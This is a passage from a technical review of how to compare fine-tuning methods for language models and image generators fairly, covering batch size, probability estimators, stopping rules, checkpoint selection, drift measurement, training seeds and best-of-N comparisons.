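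The amount of supervised training beforehand can also change the ranking, even with identical preference data and losses. ASFT beat ORPO and SimPO when the model had been trained on only 3 percent of UltraChat, but came last when the model had been trained on the full set. The 3 percent runs reused the settings chosen for the full set, so they don't show whether the ranking would hold if the settings were retuned.

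### PPO and DPO

All of these results concern offline training on stored pairs, and Gorbatovski and colleagues warn that they may not carry over to methods that generate new answers. The results therefore don't settle the older dispute over whether PPO or DPO is better. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), Xu and colleagues argued that PPO does better when it is well tuned, which includes using a large batch. Ivison and colleagues also found that PPO did better in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), although improving the preference data made more difference than the choice of algorithm.

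Xu and colleagues' finding makes batch size directly relevant to the dispute. If PPO needs a large batch and DPO doesn't, giving both a small batch puts PPO at a disadvantage even though the settings match. Researchers could test this by running both methods at small and large batch sizes, retuning the learning rate each time.

Raheja and Pochhi also give a formal version of their coverage argument, which would apply even with perfect tuning. It uses the ratio of an answer's probability under the model to its probability in the source of the training data. If a good answer has a probability of 1 in 100 under the model and 1 in 100,000 in the data source, the ratio is 1,000, and a stored dataset will rarely contain that answer. According to a theorem by Song and colleagues, offline methods such as DPO are guaranteed to reach the best model only if this ratio is bounded for every model that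 training could produce, while for online methods such as PPO it has to be bounded only for the best model.

The theorem establishes when a method is guaranteed to succeed, not how many points it will gain or lose on a benchmark. The methods also differ in when they limit drift from the reference model. PPO penalizes drift throughout training. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO's loss enforces the corresponding limit only at the optimal solution, so a partly trained model can drift further.

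HyPO, a hybrid method, applies the DPO loss to stored pairs but measures drift on newly generated answers. Comparing DPO, HyPO and PPO from the same starting model would show how much of PPO's lead comes from controlling drift and how much from learning from new answers.

### Image generators: the loss or the probability estimate

Fine-tuning methods for image generators have to estimate the probability of a finished image, and papers that introduce a new loss often change the estimate too. Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of these two changes in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with different combinations of loss, estimator and sampler (the procedure that turns noise into an image).

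The trajectory estimate adds up the log-probabilities of all the denoising steps that produced the image. Flow-GRPO, an adaptation of GRPO to flow models, uses a version of it. The estimate requires the program to store the whole path and the sampler to add noise at each step.

The other estimate needs only the finished image $x_0$. The program mixes it with fresh noise $\varepsilon$ to get $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\varepsilon$, where $t$ is the noise level between 0 and 1, and checks how well the network predicts the direction from image to noise. Apart from a constant that doesn't affect training, the estimate is

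$$\log \pi_\theta(x_0) \approx -\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\Big[w(t)\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t)-(\varepsilon-x_0)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the network's prediction, $w(t)$ weights each noise level and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over noise levels and noise samples. A smaller prediction error means a higher estimated probability. Researchers call this an ELBO estimate because it derives from the evidence lower bound. It works with any sampler, including a deterministic one.

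Choi and colleagues tested four losses: EPG, PEPG, PAR and GRPO. EPG is a plain policy gradient that weights each image by its reward minus the group average. PEPG adds a penalty for moving away from the weights that generated the images, and PAR turns the same idea into a regression. Choi and colleagues proved that EPG, PEPG and PAR have the same ideal solution. GRPO uses clipping and divides by the standard deviation.

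Each round used 48 prompts, with 24 images per prompt. The table shows GenEval scores, which were also the training reward, and an automatic aesthetic score.

| Loss | Estimate | Sampler | Updates per round | GenEval | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPG | Trajectory | Random | Not listed | 0.92 | 4.55 |
| EPG | Trajectory | Random, with guidance | Not listed | 0.95 | 5.12 |
| EPG | ELBO | Random | 1 | 0.90 | 5.03 |
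| EPG | ELBO | Deterministic | 2 | 0.96 | 5.33 |
| PEPG | ELBO | Random | 2 | 0.96 | 5.47 |
| PEPG | ELBO | Deterministic | 2 | 0.96 | 5.33 |
| PAR | ELBO | Random | 1 | 0.94 | 5.26 |
| PAR | ELBO | Deterministic | 2 | 0.96 | 5.42 |
| GRPO | ELBO | Deterministic | Not listed | 0.94 | 5.10 |

The four losses scored between 0.94 and 0.96 with the ELBO estimate and the deterministic sampler. GRPO's clipping gave no visible advantage. Over three runs each, PEPG averaged 0.95 and PAR 0.96, so the choice between the two made little difference.

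The estimates differed much more in computing time. With the ELBO estimate and deterministic sampling, PEPG took about 90 GPU-hours to reach 0.95 and PAR took about 102. Flow-GRPO took 423. EPG with the trajectory estimate took about 750 and, according to the same table, reached only 0.93. Choi and colleagues conclude that the probability estimate matters more than the loss.

That conclusion holds for training efficiency but not clearly for final quality. Only the first and third rows differ in the estimate but share the same loss and kind of sampler, with no guidance. Between those two, the trajectory estimate scored slightly higher, 0.92 against 0.90. Choi and colleagues report six scores for these two runs, and each estimate did better on three. Adding guidance to the trajectory run raised its GenEval score by 0.03, more than the 0.02 difference between the estimates.

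The weighting inside the ELBO estimate can also determine whether training works. A common choice, $w(t) = (1-t)/t$, gives a slightly noisy image at $t = 0.1$ a weight of 9 and a very noisy one at $t = 0.9$ a weight of 0.11. The two versions with this weighting did poorly, while four versions with other weightings trained stably. Reporting only "ELBO" therefore leaves out an important setting.

### Prompts seen and hours spent

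The ELBO runs with random and deterministic sampling needed a similar number of prompts to reach 0.95, but random sampling took 40 steps to produce a usable image and deterministic sampling took 10. Choi and colleagues report that the random-sampling run was 1.24 times faster than Flow-GRPO and the deterministic run 4.68 times faster, which works out at about 341 and 90 GPU-hours.

The ratio between those times is 3.8, close to the fourfold difference in steps. More steps lengthen both generation and training, because the training loop goes through every noise level the sampler used. A 40-step sampler therefore requires about four times as many trained evaluations per image, so the choice of sampler also changed how much training each image received.

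These figures suggest that much of the ELBO estimate's advantage comes from the sampler it allows, which takes less compute. With random sampling, the ELBO estimate was only 1.24 times faster than Flow-GRPO. That comparison is also uneven, because Flow-GRPO sampled in 10 random steps and used guidance.

### An unmatched number of updates

The number of weight updates could also explain some of the score differences in Choi and colleagues' table. The four runs listed with two updates per round all scored 0.96, while the two with one update per round scored 0.90 and 0.94. Every run had 360 rounds, so the first group made 720 updates and the second made 360.

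EPG's GenEval score rose from 0.90 with random sampling to 0.96 with deterministic sampling, but the number of updates also doubled. The random run was also the only one that needed a limit on gradient size to stay stable. PEPG used two updates per round with both samplers and scored 0.96 both times. This suggests that the extra updates, not the sampler, account for much of EPG's gain. The evidence isn't firm, because another settings table in the paper gives one update per round for random sampling in general.

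The comparison with DiffusionNFT has the same problem. Choi and colleagues report that their PEPG recipe is twice as efficient as DiffusionNFT, but PEPG made two updates per round and DiffusionNFT made one. Running both methods with the same number of updates per round would show how much of the advantage comes from the new recipe.

Other conditions also favoured the ELBO runs. Most settings came from DiffusionNFT, which, like the ELBO estimate, learns from finished images. If the trajectory runs used the same learning rate, it may not have suited them. Choi and colleagues took Flow-GRPO's final scores from a released checkpoint, which avoids a poor reproduction but keeps its developers' budget and settings. They retrained another baseline, AWM, without guidance to match their own setup, and it scored 0.89. Their own GRPO run scored 0.94. Both combine a GRPO-style loss with an ELBO estimate,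 so the gap must come from details such as weighting, clipping and training length.

The untrained generator scores 0.24 without guidance but 0.63 with it, so a user who normally turns guidance on would see a smaller gain than the headline improvement from 0.24 to 0.95. Choi and colleagues also trained a second generator, FLUX.1-dev, which reached 0.93, but they tried only their final recipe on it. The evidence about which part of the recipe matters therefore comes from one generator.

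### The same images, divided differently

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion by rewriting the losses. *Reward Score Matching* showed that many methods for fine-tuning image generators train the network toward the same kind of target, the original model's prediction plus a correction toward higher reward. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate the correction and how strongly they apply it at each denoising step. In this form, GRPO and BranchGRPO have identical coefficients and differ only in the branching.

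Lee and colleagues then changed how TempFlow-GRPO, another branching method, allocates its computation. The published version creates the same number of branches at every step it trains. For an aesthetic reward, they moved branches toward the later steps, where the estimates are noisiest, and dropped one step that remained too noisy to be useful. They also made clipping comparable across steps. The new version improved faster without using more computation per round.

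For GenEval they moved the branches the other way, toward the early steps that determine which objects appear and where. This version reached 0.97 and, by their estimate, trained five times faster than TempFlow-GRPO. A ranking of branching schedules under one reward may therefore not hold under another. The speedup estimate is less reliable than the aesthetic result, because Lee and colleagues didn't rerun TempFlow-GRPO on GenEval but reconstructed its curve from a figure in the original paper. Differences in code and hardware may account for part of the speedup.

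The performance of VGG-Flow, Residual ∇-DB and SQDF, which all use the reward model's gradient, also dropped sharply when Lee and colleagues trained them with HPSv2.1 as the reward and prompts from GenEval. Their developers had tested them mainly on visual appeal, or on prompts that required little specific content. These methods estimate the final image from a half-finished one, and the estimate is poor at early steps. Errors at those steps do little harm to an aesthetic score but a lot to the placement of objects.

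### Which changes came from batch size

Few of these results say anything directly about batch size or the number of updates:

| Comparison | What changed | Batch size and updates | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO and DPO | First stage, imitation term | Same batch size, similar limit on updates | ORPO went from 8.6 points behind to about level |
| ORPO and other pairwise methods | β | Same | ORPO moved from fourth to first on one score |
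| ASFT and ORPO | Amount of supervised data | Same in the preference stage | ASFT led at 3 percent and trailed at 100 percent |
| EPG with two samplers | Sampler | 360 and 720 updates | The apparent gain may come from the updates |
| TempFlow-GRPO, old and new | Division of branches, clipping | Similar computation per round | The new version improved faster |

Gorbatovski and colleagues used a batch size of 128 throughout, so unequal batches cannot explain their results, but the methods might not rank the same way at 32 or 512. Pointwise and pairwise losses might well respond differently to batch size, since they use each pair differently.

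The DexOPD experiments provide more direct evidence. DexOPD still led the other distillation methods with a third of the batch size, but if training had stopped at update 400, its GenEval score would have been lower than DreOPD's final score.

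## When to stop training and how to score the results

Anyone who compares two methods has to decide when to stop training, which saved model to test, how to generate the test outputs and what to score them with. Any of these decisions can change which method scores higher, even when both had the same budget and equally careful tuning.

### Two learning curves that cross

Suppose an experimenter trains two copies of the same model, one with method A and one with method B, and measures the percentage of correct answers each gives as training goes on. Method A improves quickly and levels off early, while method B starts slowly but reaches a higher score.

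| Trajectories generated | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 60 | 55 |
| 20,000 | 64 | 61 |
| 40,000 | 66 | 68 |
| 80,000 | 67 | 72 |

The curves cross at about 32,000 trajectories. Suppose also that A makes one weight update per 40 trajectories and takes one GPU-hour per 1,000, while B makes one update per 80 trajectories and takes two GPU-hours per 1,000. The winner of these two runs then depends on the stopping rule:

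| Stopping rule | Method A | Method B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 trajectories | 64 | 61 | A |
| 500 updates | 64 | 68 | B |
| 40 GPU-hours | 66 | 61 | A |
| 80 GPU-hours | 67 | 68 | B |
| First to reach 60 | 10 GPU-hours | 37 GPU-hours | A |
| First to reach 68 | Not reached | 80 GPU-hours | B |

A fixed number of samples suits a team whose main expense is generating or scoring outputs. A fixed number of GPU-hours suits a team that rents its hardware, although GPU-hours also depend on the code. A fixed number of updates is hard to justify here, because 500 updates give B 40,000 trajectories and A only 20,000. It makes more sense when both methods use the same number of trajectories per update and differ only in the loss.

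The time to reach a target is useful when a product needs a certain accuracy and gains little from anything above it. But this measure is sensitive to noise. If a model's true score is one standard error below the target, each test has a 16 percent chance of giving a score above it. With ten tests whose errors are independent, the chance of at least one such score is 82 percent, so frequent testing makes a method look faster. It helps to test all methods at the same intervals and to require two scores in a row above the target.

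Some runs never reach the target, so they have no time to include in an average. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, studied filters that drop harmful preference pairs during DPO training and plotted the time to target for a single training run per method. When they corrupted 40 percent of the training pairs, the run with a filter that drops pairs at random never reached the target. With several runs per method, a paper can report how many reached the target and the median time, which is defined as long as more than half of them did.

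A claim about a small training budget needs runs planned for that budget. An early checkpoint from a longer run can't replace them, because its learning rate hasn't yet declined as it would have by the end of a short run.

Real curves cross too, as they did in Cheng and colleagues' group-size experiments. Model size can have a similar effect. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model at first outperformed a 72-billion-parameter one for the same compute, because the smaller model could be trained for more steps.

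Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on a way to describe whole curves. They tested language models every 100 updates on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems, with 16 answers per problem, and fitted an S-shaped formula to the share of correct answers:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_\infty - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^k}$$

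$C$ is the compute spent, $R_0$ the starting score and $R_\infty$ the ceiling that the run approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $k$ sets how steeply the score rises. For example, suppose two methods start at 0.40 with $k = 1$. The first has a ceiling of 0.55 and reaches its halfway point after 1,000 GPU-hours, and the second has a ceiling of 0.61 and reaches its halfway point after 3,000. The first method scores higher until 4,000 GPU-hours, when both score 0.52, and lower after that.

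The formula separates changes that raise the ceiling from changes that only help the model reach it sooner. Computing the model's last layer in 32-bit precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the GPUs that generate answers run continuously, instead of in separate rounds, left the ceiling about the same but got the model there sooner. If scores were compared at only one budget, both changes would appear as a higher score. Khatri and colleagues also list batch size among the choices that can shift the ceiling, so an unsuitable batch size may lower a method's ceiling as well as slow its training.

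For one 8-billion-parameter model, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. Few laboratories can use the formula at that scale, and the fits normally leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours. The fitted curve also can't turn downward, so it would not have predicted a collapse like the one Anil and colleagues saw with DDPO. A smaller laboratory can still publish the full curves and compare the methods at two or three budgets.

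### Which checkpoint to score

Training programs save many checkpoints, and a paper usually reports the score of one. Picking the checkpoint with the highest test score inflates the result, for the same reason that trying more hyperparameter settings does. Suppose every checkpoint of a run would answer 70 percent of all possible questions correctly. On a test of 500 questions, the standard error of each score would be about 2 points. If the errors were independent, the best of 5 checkpoints would score 72.4 percent on average and the best of 20 would score 73.8. A method with 20 checkpoints would therefore appear 1.4 points better, on average, than an equally good method with 5. Real checkpoints answer the same questions and make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller.

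Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*, report the best of five epochs on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH-500. They compared four ways of generating preference pairs: plain sampling, chain-of-thought prompts, tree search, and their own method, DTS, which first asks the model for several different approaches. They also give the average over the five epochs, which shows how much the choice of epoch can matter:

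| Pairs and training method | Test | Best epoch (%) | Average of five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, DPO | GSM8K | 77.6 | 74.5 |
| Chain of thought, SimPO | GSM8K | 77.6 | 53.0 |
| Tree search, ORPO | MATH-500 | 50.8 | 49.0 |
| Tree search, SimPO | MATH-500 | 50.6 | 24.2 |
| Plain sampling, SimPO | GSM8K | 80.7 | 78.9 |
| DTS, SimPO | GSM8K | 83.2 | 81.5 |

When each method is scored by its best epoch, DPO and SimPO tie on the chain-of-thought pairs, although SimPO's average is 21 points lower. Dokmeci and colleagues tried two settings for supervised fine-tuning, three for ORPO, six for SimPO and eight for DPO. Over five epochs, supervised fine-tuning therefore had 10 chances at a high score and DPO had 40.

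The choice of epoch reverses one result. On MATH-500, chain of thought beats tree search by 51.2 to 50.8 percent when each is scored at its best epoch, but tree search leads by 50.8 to 47.6 percent at the fifth and last epoch. The main result on GSM8K depends less on this choice. With SimPO, DTS leads plain sampling there by about 2.5 points at either the best or the last epoch. On MATH-500, the best score for DTS is 52.4 percent against 52.2 for plain sampling, a difference of one question out of 500.

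Jia and colleagues avoided this kind of selection in their DPO experiments by scoring every method at the final update, 115, and repeating each with five training seeds. Using a fixed final checkpoint can disadvantage a method that peaks early, but no method gains from having more checkpoints to choose from.

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), which proposes a branching method for language models, notes that most papers on this kind of training don't state their rule for choosing which checkpoint to score. It compares three rules across its 24 runs. Using each benchmark's own best checkpoint, instead of one at a common budget, added 1.98 points for the baselines and 1.71 for the new method. The new method led in mathematics under all three rules, but a paper could gain nearly two points by using the best checkpoints for its own method and quoting baselines scored at a common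 budget.

Choosing a checkpoint on separate validation data avoids the inflation, but it may not improve the model's score much. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a median gap of 3.5 points between the best and worst checkpoints of a run. In 60 mathematics runs, they picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on about 300 validation examples and scored it on other questions. On average, the chosen checkpoint beat the final one by 0.01 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.33 to +0.35. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss scored 0.70 points below the final one.

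Those were supervised runs, and reinforcement learning is less stable. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) compares several rules for choosing a checkpoint, over 12 cases for each training set. The checkpoint with the highest validation reward was the best choice in four cases after training on GSM8K and in none after training on DeepScaleR. The last checkpoint was best in two cases for each training set. Neither rule is reliable enough to use without checking, so it's worth reporting the final checkpoint alongside the selected one.

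If experimenters select checkpoints, every method should have the same number of candidates, and the prompts used for selection shouldn't appear in the test. *PragReST* (2026), which trains language models to understand implied meaning, used one fixed selection set for all checkpoints of a model and kept it separate from the test benchmarks. When there is only one set of prompts, experimenters can split it at random, choose a checkpoint on one half and score it on the other. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) did this with 200 splits and reported the checkpoint that won most often. Chang and colleagues use similar splits to measure how much selection inflates the score, by scoring the chosen checkpoint on both halves and taking the difference.

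### Higher reward, worse outputs

A generator can get a higher reward by moving further from its starting model, but its outputs may get worse as it does. It might shift toward a style that the reward model overrates, or lose abilities that the reward doesn't measure. A method that only weakly limits this drift can therefore score best when methods are compared by reward alone.

The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

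$$D = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid c)}\right]$$

To measure the divergence, the experimenter generates outputs with the fine-tuned model, subtracts each output's log-probability under the starting model from its log-probability under the fine-tuned model, and averages the differences. If the outputs have an average log-probability of −40 under the fine-tuned model and −46 under the starting model, the divergence is 6. In a comparison, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ has to be the starting model for every method, including those that replace their reference during training.

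Suppose method A ends with a reward of 9 at a divergence of 40, and method B with a reward of 8 at a divergence of 10. These two points don't show which method is better. Training each method with several values of β, or testing several checkpoints, gives a curve of reward against divergence for each. If A's reward is 7 at a divergence of 10, B gets more reward at the same divergence, and A's higher final reward comes from its larger divergence.

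A second plot, with the same horizontal axis, should show human judgements or a score not used in training. If the training reward keeps rising while this second measure falls, the generator has started to exploit the reward. The two plots work best together because equal divergence doesn't guarantee equal harm. One model may have changed its style and another its ability to draw hands.

Divergence is harder to measure for images because the probability of a finished image is intractable. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* estimates it from the difference between two models' denoising losses on the same training images. The method stops updating the reference model once this estimate passes a threshold, because updating it every 32 steps without a limit left the generator unable to produce plausible images. Approximation errors can make the estimate negative,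 so the program takes its absolute value. The estimate is good enough for deciding when to stop the updates, but less so for a published plot, because it uses stored images and may miss problems that appear only in the generator's own outputs. All methods in such a plot should be measured with the same estimator, images and noise levels.

The choice of scorer can also change the ranking. In the same paper, PickScore preferred the full method's images to the original generator's on 90.0 percent of Pick-a-Pic prompts, and those from plain supervised fine-tuning on 80.0 percent. On the aesthetic score, supervised fine-tuning was ahead, with 82.4 percent to the full method's 78.0. PickScore's developers trained it on Pick-a-Pic, which also supplied the fine-tuning pairs, so it isn't a fully independent measure, even though no method used it as a reward.

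Jia and colleagues found a similar split with language models. Their stricter filter, DTV-Loo, had the highest accuracy on held-out preference pairs, but the models trained with it on clean data scored 42.4 percent on an outside test of precise instruction-following, compared with 49.4 percent for plain DPO. Two other outside tests showed almost no difference.

Diversity needs its own measure, because a generator that draws nearly the same good picture every time can have an excellent average score. One option is an effective count, which is 1 when all the outputs for a prompt are alike and equals the number of outputs when all are clearly different. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, generated 32 images per prompt and found that the effective count fell from 4.3 with the original generator to 3.1 after reinforcement learning. Diversity also fell among correct images alone,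 which is worth checking because a broken generator can be very diverse. For tasks with right answers, the share of prompts solved at least once in $k$ tries, called pass@k, shows whether a model still has several ways to succeed.

### Evaluation seeds and training seeds

A seed is the number that starts a program's random generator. Evaluation seeds change the outputs of one trained model, for example by changing the initial noise of an image. Training seeds change the training, including the order of the data and the trajectories the model learns from, so each one produces a different model. Scoring thousands of outputs from one model can measure its performance precisely, but it can't show whether the method would do as well with another training seed.

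Accuracy can vary widely between training seeds. When Jia and colleagues trained a small language model on GSM8K with plain GRPO, the standard deviation over five seeds was 0.8 points. When they added a filter that removed the roughly 5 percent of answers with the lowest advantages, the standard deviation was 21 points and the average accuracy was 45 percent. A single training run could have made that filter look like a success or a failure.

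For the harder AIME competition problems, the same team trained each method only once because each run took more than 140 hours. They sampled 16 answers for each of 30 problems, and DTV-Loo got 13.3 percent right, compared with 10.6 percent for plain GRPO. Sampling 480 answers per model reduces the noise in the test score, but it doesn't show how much the score would vary between training runs.

Matched training seeds make small experiments more informative. Both methods use the same data order and the same random choices wherever possible, and the analysis looks at the difference within each pair of runs. Suppose five pairs differ by −0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.1 points. The mean difference is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the paired t statistic is

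$$t = \frac{0.4}{0.5/\sqrt{5}} \approx 1.79$$

With five pairs, there are four degrees of freedom, so a two-sided test at the 5 percent level requires a t statistic of at least 2.78. The observed value is well below that, although the new method won in four of the five pairs. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −0.22 to 1.02 points, so the data are consistent with both a small loss and a one-point gain. They don't show that the methods are equal. If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, nine pairs would be enough for a significant result.

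Jia and colleagues used this test to compare DTV-Loo with a filter that drops the 10 percent of pairs with the lowest reward margins. On clean data, DTV-Loo had higher average accuracy over the course of training (57.2 versus 56.5 percent, p = 0.0006), but its final accuracy was not significantly higher (56.8 versus 56.5 percent, p = 0.368). This is evidence that DTV-Loo learns faster, but not that it produces a better final model. With 40 percent of the pairs corrupted, the final difference was 3.4 points (p = 0.018), but this was one of six tests, and a simple correction for that would require a p-value below about 0.008.

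### The same sampler, steps and guidance

All models in a comparison should generate their test images with the same sampler, number of steps and guidance. A difference in guidance can easily look like an effect of training, as Choi and colleagues' scores for the untrained generator showed. Bhatnagar used the same sampler, 40 steps and the same image size for every version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

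Using the same guidance for every model is a problem for methods designed to work without guidance, such as DiffusionNFT, which needs half as much compute per image. The fairest solution is to run the main comparison at common settings and a second one with each model at the guidance that suits it, chosen on separate prompts, and to report the compute per image beside each score. Bhatnagar used separate prompts to choose the original generator's guidance from four values, and also tested the default, which gave almost the same result.

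For language models, the corresponding settings are the temperature, the prompt format and the maximum answer length. Jia and colleagues trained on AIME-style problems with answers of up to 8,192 tokens but allowed 32,768 in the final test, so that the limit would cut off fewer answers. A short limit can lower the score of a method that makes the model write longer answers, because more of them are cut off.

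### How many base-model images one tuned image is worth

Instead of fine-tuning an image generator, a user can draw N images from it and keep the best, a method called best-of-N. Bhatnagar uses best-of-N to measure the value of reinforcement learning. This measure, the exchange rate, is the smallest N at which best-of-N with the original generator is as accurate as one image from the fine-tuned version.

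The study compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a public checkpoint from Flow-GRPO, trained on the GenEval reward, on 398 new GenEval-style prompts. A single image was correct for 41.2 percent of the prompts with the original generator and 68.0 percent with the fine-tuned model. With a perfect picker, which finds a correct image whenever there is one, the exchange rate was 7.5 (95 percent interval 5.9 to 10.0). If every prompt were equally hard, three tries from the original generator would have been more than enough to match the fine-tuned model. The rate is higher because the original generator succeeds often on some prompts and almost never on others.

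Nobody has a perfect picker, so Bhatnagar also tested a vision-language model that judges whether each image matches the prompt. A written plan set this picker, 16 images per prompt and one main test before any test images existed. The picked image was correct for 58.8 percent of prompts, 9.3 points below a single image from the fine-tuned model. Using 32 images per prompt raised this only to 60.3 percent. The 16 images included a correct one for 75.6 percent of prompts, so the picker often missed it.

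The size of the gap depends heavily on who judges the images. The main test required two automatic judges, an object detector and a second vision-language model, to agree. People then judged one selected image and one fine-tuned image for each prompt, without knowing which model made each image. The table shows the results for these same 796 images.

| Judge | Best-of-16 minus one fine-tuned image (points) |
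|---|---|
| People | −5.5 |
| Detector | −10.8 |
| Vision-language model | +0.5 |
| Both automatic judges | −10.1 |

A second human check on new images found a gap of 6.5 points. Bhatnagar decided on the first human check after seeing the main result, but planned the second before drawing its images.

The two automatic judges erred in opposite directions. The detector recognised 89.7 percent of the correct fine-tuned images but only 78.9 percent of the correct best-of-16 images. It was not used in training, but it works like the GenEval reward and uses the same colour classifier. The vision-language judge accepted 34.7 percent of the wrong best-of-16 images but only 18.8 percent of the wrong fine-tuned ones. A similar model had picked each best-of-16 image from 16 candidates, so the mistakes left in those images tended to be ones that such models miss. A judge therefore has to work differently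 from both the training reward and the model that picks the images, and people should check at least some of the selected images.

The average also combines very different results for two kinds of prompt. About a fifth of the prompts asked for a position, such as one object to the left of another. For these, a person looking through eight images from the original model found a correct one for 51.9 percent of prompts, while a single image from the fine-tuned model was correct for 92.4 percent. For the other prompts, three original images were about as good as one fine-tuned image. The overall exchange rate therefore depends on how many position prompts the test contains. The prompts also follow the wording used in the fine-tuning, which may favour the fine-tuned model.

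The exchange rate is based on the assumption that a model will always solve a prompt given enough tries. With up to 128 tries per prompt, the fine-tuned model solved 20 prompts that the original model missed, and the original solved 3 that the fine-tuned model missed. With 1,024 tries, the original model solved 10 of the 20 it had missed.

Each of these intervals describes a particular checkpoint. A second Flow-GRPO run left a gap of 10.9 points on the main test, but a run without the penalty for drifting from the starting model left no gap. The exchange rate for DiffusionNFT was 5.2, with an interval from 4.1 to 7.0. That interval overlaps Flow-GRPO's, so these results don't show which method is better.

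The choice between training and extra sampling also depends on how many images a team expects to serve. On an A100 GPU, best-of-16 took 28.7 seconds per prompt, compared with 1.75 seconds for one fine-tuned image. At that difference, 1,000 GPU-hours of training save GPU time overall after about 134,000 prompts. Flow-GRPO needed about 2,000 GPU-hours, which doubles the number of prompts required. For the recipe by Choi and colleagues, which uses much less compute, Bhatnagar puts the break-even point at about 36,000 prompts.
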